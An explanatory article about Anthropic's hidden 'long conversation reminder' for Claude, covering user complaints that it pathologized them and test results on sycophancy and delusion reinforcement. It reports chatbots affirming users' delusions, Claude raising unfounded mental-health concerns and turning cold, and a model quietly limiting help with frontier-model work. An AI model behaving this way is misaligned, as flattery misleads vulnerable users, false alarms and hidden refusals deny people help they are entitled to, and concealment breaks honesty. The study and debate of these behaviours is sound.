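# Claude's long conversation reminder and the complaint that it treated users as mentally ill

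## What the reminder said and how it reached Claude

The long conversation reminder is a block of instructions that the AI company Anthropic adds to the end of a user's message in a long chat with its chatbot, Claude. It appears between "long_conversation_reminder" tags, and the user does not see it in the chat. People began to notice it in August and September 2025. The version they found told Claude to drop flattery, criticise weak ideas and watch the person for signs of mania, psychosis or detachment from reality. Many of them complained that Claude turned cold partway through a conversation or suggested that they were mentally ill.

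### Background

In a chat, a language model such as Claude works only from the text it is given. Each time the user sends a message, the app resends the whole conversation, and the model writes its reply from that. The text it can read at once is called its context window. *Managing Context*, a guide for people who work with Claude, puts the window at 200,000 tokens, or about 150,000 words, which is longer than most novels. The guide also warns that in long sessions the user's earlier instructions get buried and the model starts to forget them.

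Some of the text in the window comes from the company, not the user. A system prompt is a set of instructions that a company gives its chatbot at the start of every conversation. Anthropic publishes the ones it uses for Claude's website and mobile apps. They are several pages long and cover topics from child safety to when Claude may use bullet points. The reminder is much shorter and is added late in the conversation.

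The reminder's wording reflects two worries that were common in 2025. One was sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or praise users even when doing so is inaccurate. Anthropic later measured this in Claude's chats by checking whether Claude would push back, hold its position when challenged, praise ideas only as much as they deserved, and speak frankly (quoted in Willison, 2026).

The other worry was about delusions that develop or deepen while a person uses a chatbot. These are popularly called "AI psychosis", which is not a diagnosis. *"AI Psychosis" in Context* (2026) argues that the name overstates the clinical picture because most emerging cases centre on delusions, often with grandiose or manic features, and typically lack the hallucinations and disordered thinking of a primary psychotic illness. *AI Craziness Mitigation Efforts*, a blog post from late October 2025, uses the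 term more loosely, for anything from the encouragement of crank ideas to real psychotic breaks. It calls GPT-4o, a model behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, the biggest source of the problem.

Both worries arise in long chats. The harms emerge through extended dialogue, as *"AI Psychosis" in Context* points out, so a test of single replies can miss them. A model that agrees slightly too readily at each step may, over hundreds of messages, help a person into a belief that it would have questioned if the person had stated it at the start.

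### The eight paragraphs

The fullest record of the 2025 text is a copy that a user posted online. Its eight paragraphs are all in the third person ("Claude does not use emojis"), like Anthropic's system prompts from that period.

Under the opening paragraph, Claude should not encourage self-destructive behaviour such as addiction, unhealthy approaches to eating or exercise, or harsh self-criticism, even if the person asks it to. In ambiguous cases, it should try to make sure the person is happy and going about things in a healthy way.

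The next instruction is that Claude never starts a reply by calling a question, idea or observation good, great, fascinating, profound or any other positive adjective; it "skips the flattery". The rule has no exception for ideas that are good.

Two short paragraphs of the reminder cover style. Claude is not to use emojis unless the person asks for them or has just used one, or emotes (actions described between asterisks, as in roleplay) unless the person specifically asks for them.

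The reminder's longest paragraph is about how Claude should respond to theories, claims and ideas. Claude should evaluate them critically, put truth ahead of agreeableness, and respectfully point out the flaws or lack of evidence in any that are "dubious, incorrect, ambiguous, or unverifiable". Much of the paragraph is about symbolic and metaphorical material, such as religious texts, literature, psychoanalytic theory and continental philosophy. Claude may discuss this material, but it should keep literal claims apart from figurative ones and help the user do the same. The paragraph ends with instructions to be kind and to present criticisms as Claude's own opinion.

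The next passage caused most of the trouble. If Claude notices signs that someone "may unknowingly be experiencing" mania, psychosis, dissociation or a loss of attachment with reality, it should avoid reinforcing the relevant beliefs. It should state its concerns openly, without sugar-coating them or talking down to the person, and it can suggest talking to a professional or someone the person trusts. Claude also "remains vigilant" for a growing detachment from reality, even if the conversation began with harmless thinking. The passage doesn't require Claude to diagnose anyone, but the words "signs" and "may" set a low threshold, and there is no guidance on how to tell a symptom from an eccentric belief, a piece of fiction or a plain disagreement.

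The last two paragraphs are milder. In the first, Claude gives honest feedback even when it isn't what the person hopes to hear, stays objective about conflicts between people and points out false assumptions, on the grounds that kindness with honesty often serves long-term wellbeing best. In the second, Claude keeps track of when it is playing a role, and breaks character if the person's wellbeing requires it or if a long roleplay seems to have created confusion about what Claude is.

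### How far other evidence supports the copy

Anthropic's system prompts from the autumn of 2025 name the tags but don't include the text between them, so the copy has to be checked against other sources. The system prompt that Anthropic published for Claude Opus 4.1, its most powerful model in August 2025, supports it well. That prompt contains all eight paragraphs, almost word for word and in the same order, with other material between them. The only real difference is that its passage on self-destructive behaviour ends with a sentence against producing content that is not in the person's best interests, which the copy lacks.

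In *The Long Conversation Problem*, a hostile article in UX Magazine, Fitzgerald quotes from the reminder's passages on praise, theories, mental health and honest feedback, and his wording also matches the copy. He writes that users could read these passages in Claude's thinking log, the visible record of what the model writes as it reasons before answering. Presumably Claude was quoting the reminder while it worked out how to respond.

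This agreement doesn't prove by itself that the copy is genuine. Anyone could have put the eight paragraphs together from Anthropic's public page, and a confused Opus 4.1 could have recited pieces of its own system prompt and called them a reminder. There is better evidence in the system prompt for the next model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, where Anthropic confirmed the name of the tag, who adds the text and where it goes. Together with the quotations, this makes it very likely that the copy is genuine. It is still uncertain whether Anthropic sent the same text to every user and every model throughout the period.

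The published prompts also don't show everything that Claude reads. In *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026) questioned a later model about its rules for ending a chat and concluded that Anthropic still leaves crucial portions of its instructions unpublished. Anthropic says on its current index page, *System prompts*, that for current models it publishes one version, which it uses in some chats with web search off, and that other chats run on unpublished versions. Both statements date from well after 2025, but they are a reason for some caution about what Claude read in any particular user's chat.

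### Delivery and trigger

Anthropic explains the mechanism in a few lines at the end of the first Sonnet 4.5 system prompt. Claude "may forget its instructions over long conversations", so a set of reminders may appear inside the tags, and Anthropic adds them to the end of the person's message. Claude should follow them if they are relevant and otherwise continue as normal. Anthropic's *System Prompts*, a dated archive, has the same notice in the 15 October 2025 prompt for Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model.

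In practice the steps run like this:

1. The conversation opens with the system prompt, and the user and Claude exchange messages below it.
2. Once some condition holds, Anthropic attaches the block to the next message that the user sends. The user's screen shows only the user's own words.
3. Claude receives the system prompt, the whole exchange, the new message and the block as one continuous text. The block comes last, and Claude then writes its reply.

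The reminder can appear repeatedly in one chat. Fitzgerald says it turned up several times in the thinking logs while he was writing his article.

Codependent AI's *The Truth About Long Conversation Reminders* (April 2026) gives a user's account of the process. It is credited to Mary Vale, who has a relationship with a persona running on Claude, and to the persona, "Simon Vale". According to the article, the reminder belongs mainly to the claude.ai website and does not appear in the same form when a developer's program connects to Claude through Anthropic's programming interface. The article also says the reminder reaches the model as though the user had written it. The persona's description of how this looks "from inside" is not good evidence, because a model's account of its own workings can be fluent but wrong. But the claim about where the text appears does not depend on that description,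 because Anthropic states that it adds the text to the user's message.

The trigger is much less clear. The reminder mentions long conversations but gives no number of messages or tokens. Codependent AI says that it arrives either when a chat passes a certain length or when a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, flags something. The article also claims that particular words set it off. Fitzgerald, by contrast, reports that the reminder appears regardless of what the conversation is about. *AI Craziness Mitigation Efforts* says that Claude.ai inserts text both in long chats and in chats that a safety check has flagged, but it discusses several kinds of insertion together.

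The reminder's name and the official explanation both suggest that length, rather than keywords, was the main condition for sending it, though the exact threshold is unknown. Anthropic's later prompts mention a classifier "or some other condition", but that sentence covers several reminders, including ones about images, hacking and copyright, so it does not establish that a classifier ever triggered this one.

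The start date is uncertain too. One of the earliest dated accounts is a post that Mary Vale published on 10 September 2025. Some days earlier, in a conversation at three in the morning, Claude had broken character, treated her attachment to the persona as a possible delusion and suggested professional help. The extracts that Codependent AI reprints from the post describe Claude's behaviour but never mention the tag; the 2026 article links the two. The article also says the model was Sonnet 4.5, but Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 on 29 September, the date of Fortune's *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model it says can build software* (2025), so Vale must have been talking to an earlier model.

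### One reminder, two system prompts

The reminder's effect depended on what Claude's instructions already said, and those instructions differed a good deal between Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic released Opus 4.1 on 5 August 2025 (*Claude Opus 4.1*, 2025), eight weeks before Sonnet 4.5. The table compares the reminder's eight paragraphs with the published system prompt for Opus 4.1 and the first one for Sonnet 4.5.

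| Passage | In the Opus 4.1 prompt | In the first Sonnet 4.5 prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Self-destructive behaviour | Yes | Yes |
| No opening praise | Yes | No |
| Emojis | Yes | Yes |
| Emotes | Yes | Yes |
| Criticism of theories and claims | Yes | No |
| Signs of mania or psychosis | Yes | Yes |
| Honest feedback | Yes | No |
| Breaking character in roleplay | Yes | No |
| Notice that reminders may appear | No | Yes |

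Some of the wording in the Opus 4.1 prompt was probably new that summer. *Opus 4.1 Is An Incremental Improvement*, posted on the forum LessWrong the week of the release, reports that Anthropic had just changed the Claude.ai system prompt in a way that helped with sycophancy. It credits the changes to Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's character at Anthropic. The passage on criticising theories fits that description, although the post does not quote it.

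By the end of September, Anthropic had left that passage and the ban on opening praise out of the prompt for Sonnet 4.5. The company may have thought the new model didn't need them. *Introducing Claude Sonnet 4.5* credits better capabilities and safety training with reducing sycophancy and the tendency to encourage delusional thinking.

A prompt does not record how the model behaved, so we can only infer whether the reminder caused a sudden change of tone. Early in a chat, nothing in the published prompt stops Claude from calling an idea fascinating or tells it to look for flaws in a theory. If Anthropic sent Sonnet 4.5 the 2025 text unchanged, the reminder then adds four instructions that are new to the conversation. Three push Claude towards criticism and the fourth towards stepping out of a role. Someone who had spent the afternoon on a speculative theory or a shared story would have good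 reason to notice the change.

Opus 4.1 had the same instructions from the first message, so the reminder added nothing new, but their position probably matters. *Reminders*, a page of advice for programmers who use AI, says that models give more weight to what they read recently, and recommends repeating important instructions for that reason. If the original instructions had lost influence over a long chat, repeating them would have suddenly restored it. The user would then also see an abrupt change, in this case back towards the way Claude had behaved at the start. Opus 4.1's published prompt also lacked the notice about reminders, so it didn't explain where the block came from or advise Claude to ignore it when it was irrelevant.

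The reminder also repeated the system prompts selectively. Both prompts ask Claude to keep a "natural, warm, and empathetic" tone in casual or emotional conversations and to offer emotional support, but the reminder leaves out these requests. So just before replying, Claude reread the instructions to criticise and to watch for illness, while the instruction to be warm appeared only at the start of a very long text. For an Opus 4.1 user in early September, the system prompt already contained the reminder's instructions, so if the reminder changed Claude's tone, it most likely did so through this selection and its position just before the reply.

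## What users and critics reported

People complained about the reminder in essays, blog posts, comments and a petition. Their four main complaints were that Claude suggested without good grounds that someone was ill, that it turned cold or hostile, that it kept returning to the reminder when the user wanted to work on something else, and that reading the instructions made people feel watched or begin to doubt themselves. A single account often mixes several of these complaints, but each needs its own evidence, because a cold reply can contain a justified concern, and reading the instructions can upset someone even if Claude's next reply is friendly.

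### The two fullest accounts

Mary Vale gives the most detailed account of Claude raising a mental health concern. She describes a conversation at three in the morning in which Claude dropped the Simon persona and questioned her attachment to him. She says she was in a vulnerable state at the time.

In the September post that Codependent AI reprints in part, Vale argued that taking away an established source of comfort in the middle of a bond is harmful, because continuity calms people and losing it distresses them. She also objected to the clinical language. "A chatbot is not your psychiatrist", she wrote, and she accused Claude of more or less diagnosing her without saying so.

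Vale went back at 9:18 the next morning, calmer, and explained what the relationship meant to her. By her account, Claude apologised profusely and agreed that it had been wrong to pathologize her by treating an ordinary feeling as a symptom of illness.

Fitzgerald complains instead about the experience of reading the instructions in the thinking log, and Claude never tells anyone in his essay that they are ill. He compares the experience to sitting in a restaurant and hearing the manager tell the waiter over an intercom that the customer at table 7 has stayed too long and needs watching. His one case study is an unnamed user with expertise in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend. During a productive theoretical discussion with Claude, the user sees the passage about criticising theories appear in the log and feels betrayed and angry, although Claude has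 not criticised anything at that point.

The essay is undated but probably comes from around late October 2025. It first appeared on Substack, where a reader's comment complains about OpenAI's "forced routing" of chats, which users were objecting to by then.

Fitzgerald's summary of the reminder is harsher than its text. He says it instructs Claude to replace enthusiasm with cold "objectivity" and to treat long engagement as inherently suspicious. The text calls for kindness in criticism and never describes a long conversation as a bad sign, though readers could easily infer that from a warning that appears only in long conversations. A commenter on the Substack version of Fitzgerald's essay mocks it as the work of an AI. Fitzgerald mentions that the reminder appeared right after discussions of how dehumanizing it was, so he was evidently discussing the subject with Claude as he wrote. Claude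 may have encouraged some of the essay's stronger language, such as the claim that the psychological impact is "immediate and devastating".

### How common the problem was

Codependent AI lists other objections: a petition asking Anthropic to "remove the long conversation reminder (LCR) as it actively harms users", an essay by Christina Souch titled *When Safety Features Become Safety Hazards*, and two posts on the website ai-consciousness.org, one of them about the reminder's "dampening effect". According to the article, the pressure from the petition came in late 2025, and the community was grieving and wanted to read little except posts about how much the reminders hurt.

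The objection was shared and organised, but the number of complaints can't show how common the problem was, because nobody outside Anthropic knows how many long chats received the reminder without incident. The critics were also self-selected. Users whose chats went fine had little reason to find out that the hidden reminder existed, let alone write an essay about it.

Even a careful user can misjudge how often a problem occurs. In July 2026 a writer for Android Authority described a later problem, Claude's resistance to hypothetical questions. At first Claude seemed to him to push back in every other conversation, but when he spent a weekend trying to provoke this on three models, he got real pushback in one of about six chats. Six chats are too few to establish a rate, and he was not writing about the reminder, but the difference between his impression and his test is a good reason to distrust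 words like "every" and "always" in the 2025 complaints.

Some of the sharpest remarks from that autumn concern other instructions and should not be counted as complaints about the reminder. *AI Craziness Mitigation Efforts* collects several users' angry reactions to instructions that came with Claude's new memory feature in October 2025 and told it to discourage emotional attachment. One user did "not recall ordering my claude dry", and another asked whether news stories about "AI psychosis" had panicked the company. Vale's story also includes a second episode that October, in which a different inserted instruction told Claude to treat her as potentially malicious.

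Most support for a less warm Claude came from people who were not discussing the reminder. Belshaw's *One of the affordances of AI* reproduces a message from a user who was close to cancelling their account because Claude kept praising their comments, expressing interest in their ideas and sympathising with their personal difficulties. The user had complained in several chats, but nothing had changed. A rule against opening praise would have been an improvement for this user. A commenter on *AI Craziness Mitigation Efforts* made a more qualified case for distance, arguing that a professional therapist should avoid a personal relationship with a client, but that language models may lack the reflective capacity to keep that distance properly.

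The post criticizes Anthropic but also accuses many fellow critics of catastrophizing. It says that Claude.ai already capped chat length and that people should mostly have long conversations by other means. Its main assumption is that nothing very troubling would happen if Anthropic removed such instructions, but it concedes that this could be wrong, since insiders know more.

### Suggestions of illness

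Vale's account does not include enough about what she wrote or whether she was well to show that Claude raised a false alarm. Her later article explains in technical detail that Simon runs on Claude, which suggests that she had not mistaken the persona for a human. But the article does not reproduce the exchange, so readers cannot judge whether what she wrote that night gave Claude reasonable grounds for concern.

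Claude's apology doesn't settle the matter either. Claude had heard only Vale's side, and giving in when a user objects is one of the habits the reminder was supposed to correct. Claude may have judged hastily at first, without facts that Vale could have supplied if asked, or it may have judged reasonably and then given in to pressure. Vale got two opposite verdicts on her state of mind within about six hours, which is a good reason not to put much weight on either.

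It is also unclear whether the reminder was involved. Vale blamed it in April 2026, seven months after the episode, in the article that misnames the model she was using. Such a mistake is ordinary after that long and does not cast doubt on the episode itself, but it makes the article a poor guide to technical causes. If she was using Opus 4.1, whose system prompt contained the same instructions, the same thing could have happened without the reminder.

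A user's denial of being ill is weaker evidence here than it would be in most disputes, because the instruction was about people who may be ill without knowing it. Someone in a manic episode could write as indignant a post as someone Claude had misjudged. This is no reason to suspect the people who complained. Most people in long chats are not psychotic, and with instructions this loose, Claude was bound to misjudge some of them. False positives therefore very likely occurred, though none of these accounts proves one.

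Vale's other claim, that the interruption was itself harmful, has some independent support. In UWM's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, researchers who study such reminders say that people who get emotional support from a chatbot may already be sad that their companion is not human, and that pointing it out can add to their distress. They warn that in the most extreme cases it could contribute to suicidal thoughts, and that the risk probably depends on what the conversation is about. Vale already knew what Simon was, so breaking character would have told her nothing new, and Claude did it when she was already vulnerable.

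### Coldness

The accounts agree most on the change of tone, in which Claude is warm and collaborative for a long time, then abruptly becomes distant and critical. Fitzgerald says users repeatedly describe this sequence, which ends with them giving up on the conversation or looking for another product. The pattern fits the reminder's timing and content, which is decent evidence that the reminder contributed to the change.

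This evidence isn't conclusive, because Claude can also be cold in short chats. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) examined how models respond to users who express delusions and distress. In one conversation, a user who was neglecting sleep and food had come to rely on Claude Haiku 4.5 as an emotional anchor and believed it was becoming conscious. The model called this a warning sign and attributed its apparent insight to "pattern matching from training data". When the user took that directness as proof of empathy, the model did not soften its tone. The study calls this pattern "safety without warmth". It found the pattern throughout Haiku 4.5's responses and says it helped make the model more dismissive than OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

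That exchange took place within four turns, which is very early for a reminder that depends on length. Haiku 4.5 came out only in October 2025, so the study can't show what Vale or Fitzgerald encountered, but it does show that a Claude model can learn this manner in training. It also shows that a reply can be cold without raising a false alarm. The concern about the user's sleep and eating was justified, but the reply lacked the warmth that clinical guidelines describe as essential with delusional patients.

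Users of other chatbots describe something similar. *Even GPT Can Reject Me* (2025) discusses supportive conversations that suddenly give way to a scripted disclaimer or a crisis line number. Users found such responses arbitrary and unsettling, and some felt they had to "fight with AI to get empathy". The paper is about refusals, which end the help altogether, whereas the reminder let the conversation continue in a different tone. But the sense of rejection is much the same, and it seems to come more from the sudden change than from anything specific to Claude.

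*AI Craziness Mitigation Efforts* offers weaker support. It calls inserting instructions into chats terrible "across the board" and says this destroys trust, but it attributes most of these objections to Claude, which gave them when asked. A model's opinion of its own instructions is not evidence of how they affect users, especially if the person asking already dislikes them.

There is also some evidence that the coldness was not universal. IBTimes UK's *Redditors Who Believe They Are in Relationships With AI Launch Petition* covers a separate petition asking Anthropic not to retire Sonnet 4.5, the model whose system prompt first announced the reminders. Its supporters included people who relied on the model for emotional support and romance and called it a stabilising presence. Either these users seldom received a reminder, or the reminders had changed by then, or the model stayed warm enough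 despite them.

Many consistent reports can establish that a behaviour exists without establishing its cause. *Claude is telling users to go to sleep mid-session* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that hundreds of people had complained that Claude kept telling them to go to sleep. Nobody, including Anthropic, seemed fully able to explain why.

### Conversations that turned to the reminder

The evidence for the third complaint is one anonymous quotation. A user told Fitzgerald that every recent conversation, once it got long enough, had become "a meta discussion about how annoying the long conversation reminders are". The user added that this made Claude unusable for extended conversation and "iterative alignment". The last phrase resembles the name of Fitzgerald's framework, Iterative Alignment Theory, which describes how people and AI refine their thinking through feedback. The user therefore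 probably knew his work and may have been more interested in Claude's instructions than most people are.

The complaint is still plausible. Once Claude has mentioned the reminder and the user has objected, both remarks stay in the text Claude reads, and if the reminder arrives again with the next message, Claude has even more to discuss. The user's annoyance would then help keep Claude talking about the reminder. This complaint is the easiest of the four to check, because a transcript could confirm all of this without anyone judging the user's mental health.

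### Being watched, and whether safeguards should be hidden

Testimony is most reliable on the last complaint, because people know best whether they felt watched. There is no good reason to doubt that Fitzgerald did. He also claims that users who read the instructions began to question their own perceptions, but he gives no example. Only people who opened the thinking log could have been affected this way.

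Fitzgerald wants Anthropic to suspend the reminder and build any necessary safeguards into the model's training or into systems that users can't see. His best argument is that a model trained to be frank would be frank from the first message, so nobody would see its manner change halfway through. But he also asks for clear information about changes in behaviour, explicit consent before they take effect and the ability to opt out. Users couldn't consent to a hidden safeguard, or opt out of it, unless they were told it existed.

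The Substack commenter who mentioned OpenAI's routing shared his anger but rejected the remedy. The commenter wrote that doing something in the background does not make it ethical, that "surveillance is surveillance", and that a company has no right to pathologize its users. A practical objection is that if Claude turns critical, users can attribute the change to a standard block of text only if they know about the reminder. Otherwise, it looks like Claude's considered opinion of them.

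In June 2026, Anthropic chose visible safeguards over hidden ones in a different dispute. Its model Claude Fable 5 had been identifying requests related to developing frontier language models and limiting its help with them without telling the user. After an outcry, the company apologised. Willison (2026) quotes its explanation that visible safeguards can be probed, so they take time to make robust, whereas invisible ones can be targeted more narrowly and released quickly "with very few false positives". Anthropic said it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and that users should be able to see which safeguards are in place and why. From then on, users would see each time a flagged request went to an older model, Opus 4.8, as they already did with requests about cybersecurity and biology.

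None of this concerned mental health, and Anthropic did not mention the reminder, but Anthropic's stated principle is general enough to cover it. Anthropic had originally defended the hidden safeguards on Fable 5 as narrow and rarely wrong. That defense fits the reminder poorly, because the reminder seems to have gone to long chats regardless of topic, and critics mainly complained that it led Claude to see illness where there was none.

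## Anthropic's reasons and what has been measured

Anthropic gave its reasons for instructions of this kind in early August 2025, before most of the complaints. According to a Wall Street Journal article excerpted in Slashdot's *WSJ Finds 'Dozens' of Delusional Claims from AI Chats* (2025), the company said it had changed Claude's base instructions to include the instructions on users' theories and on signs of mania or psychosis that also appear in the reminder.

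Amanda Askell explained Anthropic's thinking to Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman of the New York Times for *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral* (2025), which the Indian newspaper DT Next reprinted. She said that in long conversations, chatbots can have difficulty recognising that they have wandered into absurd territory and correcting course. Anthropic was therefore having Claude treat theories critically and express concern if it detected mood shifts or grandiose thoughts. Hill and Freedman add that the company had introduced "a new system" for this but don't name it. It could have been the reminder or just the revised system prompt.

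Anthropic does not seem to have explained the reminder, apart from the notice in its prompts that Claude may forget instructions. That is a reason to repeat some text late in a chat, but not to choose these eight paragraphs. Askell faced a question close to the users' complaint in a video interview of 5 December 2025, which has a chapter titled "Does the system prompt pathologize normal behavior?"

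### The case for pushing back

Anthropic's general argument is that excessive agreement may be what someone wants to hear in the moment but may harm their long-term wellbeing. Its Societal Impacts team writes that talking to Claude should be like talking to a brilliant friend who speaks frankly about a person's situation.

Hill and Freedman's article describes the kind of case Anthropic was worried about. Allan Brooks, a recruiter living near Toronto, spent 300 hours over 21 days talking to ChatGPT about a mathematical theory that he came to believe could take down the internet. He asked for a reality check more than 50 times, and ChatGPT reassured him every time.

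The reporters then gave parts of the conversation to Claude Opus 4, the predecessor of Opus 4.1, and to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and asked each model to write the next reply. Whichever part they were given, both models responded much as ChatGPT had. When Brooks wrote that he was obsessed and hadn't eaten that day, they affirmed his breakthroughs and encouraged him to eat. The test was small, with fewer than 20 messages of context each time, and it used the API, so Claude had none of the website's instructions. But it shows that Anthropic was dealing with a weakness in its own model as well as bad publicity about a competitor's.

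Brooks finally stopped believing the theory when he described it to Gemini in a new chat. Gemini put the chance that it was true at "extremely low (approaching 0%)". Hill and Freedman attribute Gemini's different answer to its having received the whole scenario in one message instead of helping to build it piece by piece. This supports Askell's account of why long chats are a problem.

It also suggests that Claude could do much of what Anthropic wanted without looking for symptoms. In the passages that Hill and Freedman quote, Gemini judges the theory and doesn't comment on Brooks's mental health. Claude would do the same by following the reminder's paragraph on criticising claims. The paragraph on mania and psychosis needs a further justification, presumably that some dangers are not claims Claude can check. A person may be going without sleep or planning to stop taking medication, and correcting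 their mathematics won't deal with that.

Judging someone's mental state from a transcript is hard even for professionals. Nina Vasan, a Stanford psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of the Brooks chat, saw "signs of a manic episode with psychotic features". Brooks's therapist, who began seeing him in July after the delusion had ended, did not think he was psychotic or clinically delusional. They had different evidence from different times, so both judgments may have been reasonable. Claude has only the text, and under the reminder it was supposed to form a view while the conversation was still going on.

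### Anthropic's tests

In December 2025, Anthropic published a post on how it protects users' wellbeing, with test results for several models. The post covers training, the system prompt and a classifier that shows a banner with crisis resources when a chat suggests a risk of suicide or self-harm. It does not mention the reminder. Anthropic ran the tests without the system prompt to see the models' underlying tendencies, so the results do not measure the reminder's effect on users' chats.

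Three of the tests are about suicide and self-harm. In the simplest, Claude answers a single invented message, which may show clear danger, make a harmless request (about suicide prevention research, say) or be ambiguous. The second uses multi-turn conversations and checks whether Claude asks clarifying questions and offers resources without being overbearing. The third uses real conversations that users shared through the feedback button, in which an older Claude model sometimes responded badly. The model under test continues each conversation from the middle. It reads the earlier replies as its own and tends to stay consistent with them, which makes it harder to change course.

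The company used the same method for sycophancy, with a broader set of old conversations. The table gives the published figures.

| Test | Opus 4.1 | Sonnet 4.5 | Haiku 4.5 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriate reply to one message showing clear risk | 97.2% | 98.7% | 99.3% | 98.6% |
| Refusal of one harmless request | 0% | 0.075% | 0% | 0.075% |
| Appropriate handling of a multi-turn scenario | 56% | 78% | – | 86% |
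| Appropriate continuation of a real conversation about mental health struggles or self-harm | 36% | 73% | – | 91% |
| Course correction in a real conversation that may have been sycophantic | – | 16.5% | 37% | 10% |

The Opus 4.1 column is the most relevant to the reminder because Opus 4.1 was Anthropic's most powerful model when users began to complain. It did almost perfectly on single messages but badly when it had to continue an existing conversation. If Anthropic had similar results in the summer of 2025, adding instructions late in a chat was a sensible stopgap. Later models did much better without such instructions, which fits Fitzgerald's view that Anthropic should build frankness into training.

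Anthropic also ran an automated audit for sycophancy and encouragement of delusions. One Claude model played a user in a worrying scenario over dozens of exchanges, another model graded the transcript, and people checked some of the grades. Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 all scored 70–85% lower than Opus 4.1 on both measures, where lower is better. These scores are relative, so they don't show how often any of the models encouraged a delusion.

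The low figures in the table's last row seem inconsistent with this, and Anthropic accepts that they leave significant room for improvement. But the company did not specifically pick conversations in which Claude had replied badly, so some may have needed little correction.

Anthropic thinks the differences between the models reflect a trade-off between warmth and sycophancy. It attributes Haiku 4.5's top result to training that emphasised pushback. Testers found that this pushback "can sometimes feel excessive to the user", and Anthropic reduced it in Opus 4.5. The company thus acknowledges that teaching a model to disagree can make it unpleasant to talk to, which fits *Lost in Delusion*'s finding that Haiku 4.5 had a cold manner. But Anthropic was describing the effects of training, and did not say the same of the reminder.

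The refusal rates are close to zero, but they don't measure the behavior critics complained about. A model can answer a harmless question in full and still add that the user seems to be losing touch with reality, and that reply would pass the test. The multi-turn test is more relevant because an overbearing reply can lose marks, but its single score also covers several other faults.

### What outside researchers found

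The best evidence on whether Claude needs a reminder in a long chat comes from *"AI Psychosis" in Context*, by Nicholls and colleagues. In a 116-turn conversation with GPT-5 Instant, a researcher played "Lee", a depressed and withdrawn man who comes to believe that the world is a computer simulation. By the end, the chatbot had taken the name Anima and claimed to be conscious, and Lee thought he could edit reality.

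The team then sent test messages to five models, either after the whole conversation, after its first 50 turns or with no earlier conversation. In one message Lee wants to stop his psychiatric medication, and in another he wants to cut off his family. Each model received 12 of the 16 messages at all three lengths and the other four only after the full conversation, which produced 200 replies. Human raters who did not know which model had written a reply scored it from 0 to 3 on risky behaviour, such as accepting the delusion, and on safe behaviour, such as questioning it or referring Lee to outside help.

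| Model | Average risk | Average safety |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.91 | 0.33 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.60 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 1.51 | 0.37 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.26 | 2.41 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.12 | 2.35 |

The earlier conversation affected the models differently. GPT-4o's risk score rose from 0.77 with no history to 2.12 with all of it, while Claude Opus 4.5's safety score rose significantly as the delusional material accumulated. Claude had no system prompt and no reminder, so by December 2025 at least one Claude model could become more cautious in a long, strange conversation without inserted text telling it to. However, the full conversation was only about 30,000 tokens, far less than Claude's context window holds, and the team usually collected one reply per message, so the result may not hold for the longest chats.

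Nicholls and colleagues also rated warmth separately and found that it was not consistently associated with either risk or safety. The safer models often drew on their relationship with Lee and took responsibility for their earlier mistakes, so that he would not experience the change of direction as a betrayal. The reminder includes an instruction to be kind but no advice on how to change course after hours of agreement. This is a serious omission because the users who complained of coldness were mostly complaining about the change.

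A much larger test shows similar progress. In August 2026, Transluce, an independent research organisation, published results from more than 50,000 simulated conversations between users in crisis and 77 versions of AI models. GPT-4o, Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 reinforced delusions or mania in 69–82% of the relevant conversations. The newest models did so in about 2% to 36%. The result for Opus 4 is further evidence that Claude had a real problem in mid-2025.

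Transluce also compared the apps that consumers use with the programming interfaces that most researchers test. Apart from the banners with crisis resources, the models were not generally safer in the apps. This is evidence against the idea that the companies' added instructions are the main thing making the models safe. It is weaker evidence about the reminder, because the conversations averaged roughly 20 messages, which may be too short to trigger it.

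Stanford researchers tested models on conversations from 18 people whom chatbots had harmed, and their results are less reassuring about newer models. Stanford's summary reports that some behaviours linked to delusion have become less common in larger and more recent models, but that rates remain high. The sample is small, but the study has the advantage of using real conversations, while Lee and Transluce used simulated users.

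### How often it happens

Two estimates suggest that serious cases are a tiny share of chatbot use. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of possible psychosis or mania. The main source for Claude, *Who's in Charge?* (2026) by Sharma and colleagues, analysed 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations using a privacy-preserving method. It measured "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation would lead users to distorted views of reality, value judgements that were not really theirs or actions against their own values. Severe forms appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, though rates were substantially higher on personal subjects such as relationships. Anthropic's summary of the work, *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* (2026), adds that this potential appears to be increasing.

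According to Nicholls and colleagues, severe "reality distortion potential" in Claude was about as common as the signs that OpenAI counted. The two figures are not equivalent, because OpenAI counted people who seemed unwell, while Sharma and colleagues counted conversations that could mislead someone, whether or not that person was ill. Some of these conversations show Claude confirming stories of persecution or grandiose identities in emphatic, flattering language, which the reminder was meant to stop. The Sharma study supports Anthropic's worry about sycophancy, but it does not measure how often Claude made the opposite mistake.

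Rare cases can still be severe. Moore and colleagues (2026) studied the chat logs of people harmed by chatbots. According to Stanford's summary, all 19 participants treated the chatbot as a person and received messages that misrepresented its sentience or abilities, and 15 expressed romantic interest in it. The researchers, who used language models to label the messages, advise caution about the exact proportions.

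Attachment was common among people who came to harm, but the study had no comparison group of unharmed users. Many users may grow fond of a chatbot persona and remain well. A model that treated affection as a warning sign would flag most people like the 19, along with everyone else who is fond of a persona.

### False alarms

None of the tests described here measures how often Claude raises a mental health concern about someone who has no such problem. Nicholls and colleagues gave every model messages from a delusional man, and Transluce's simulated users were in crisis, so neither test included healthy people whom a model could misjudge. In August 2025, a Slashdot commenter predicted "so many false positives" if chatbots began cutting people off for seeming delusional.

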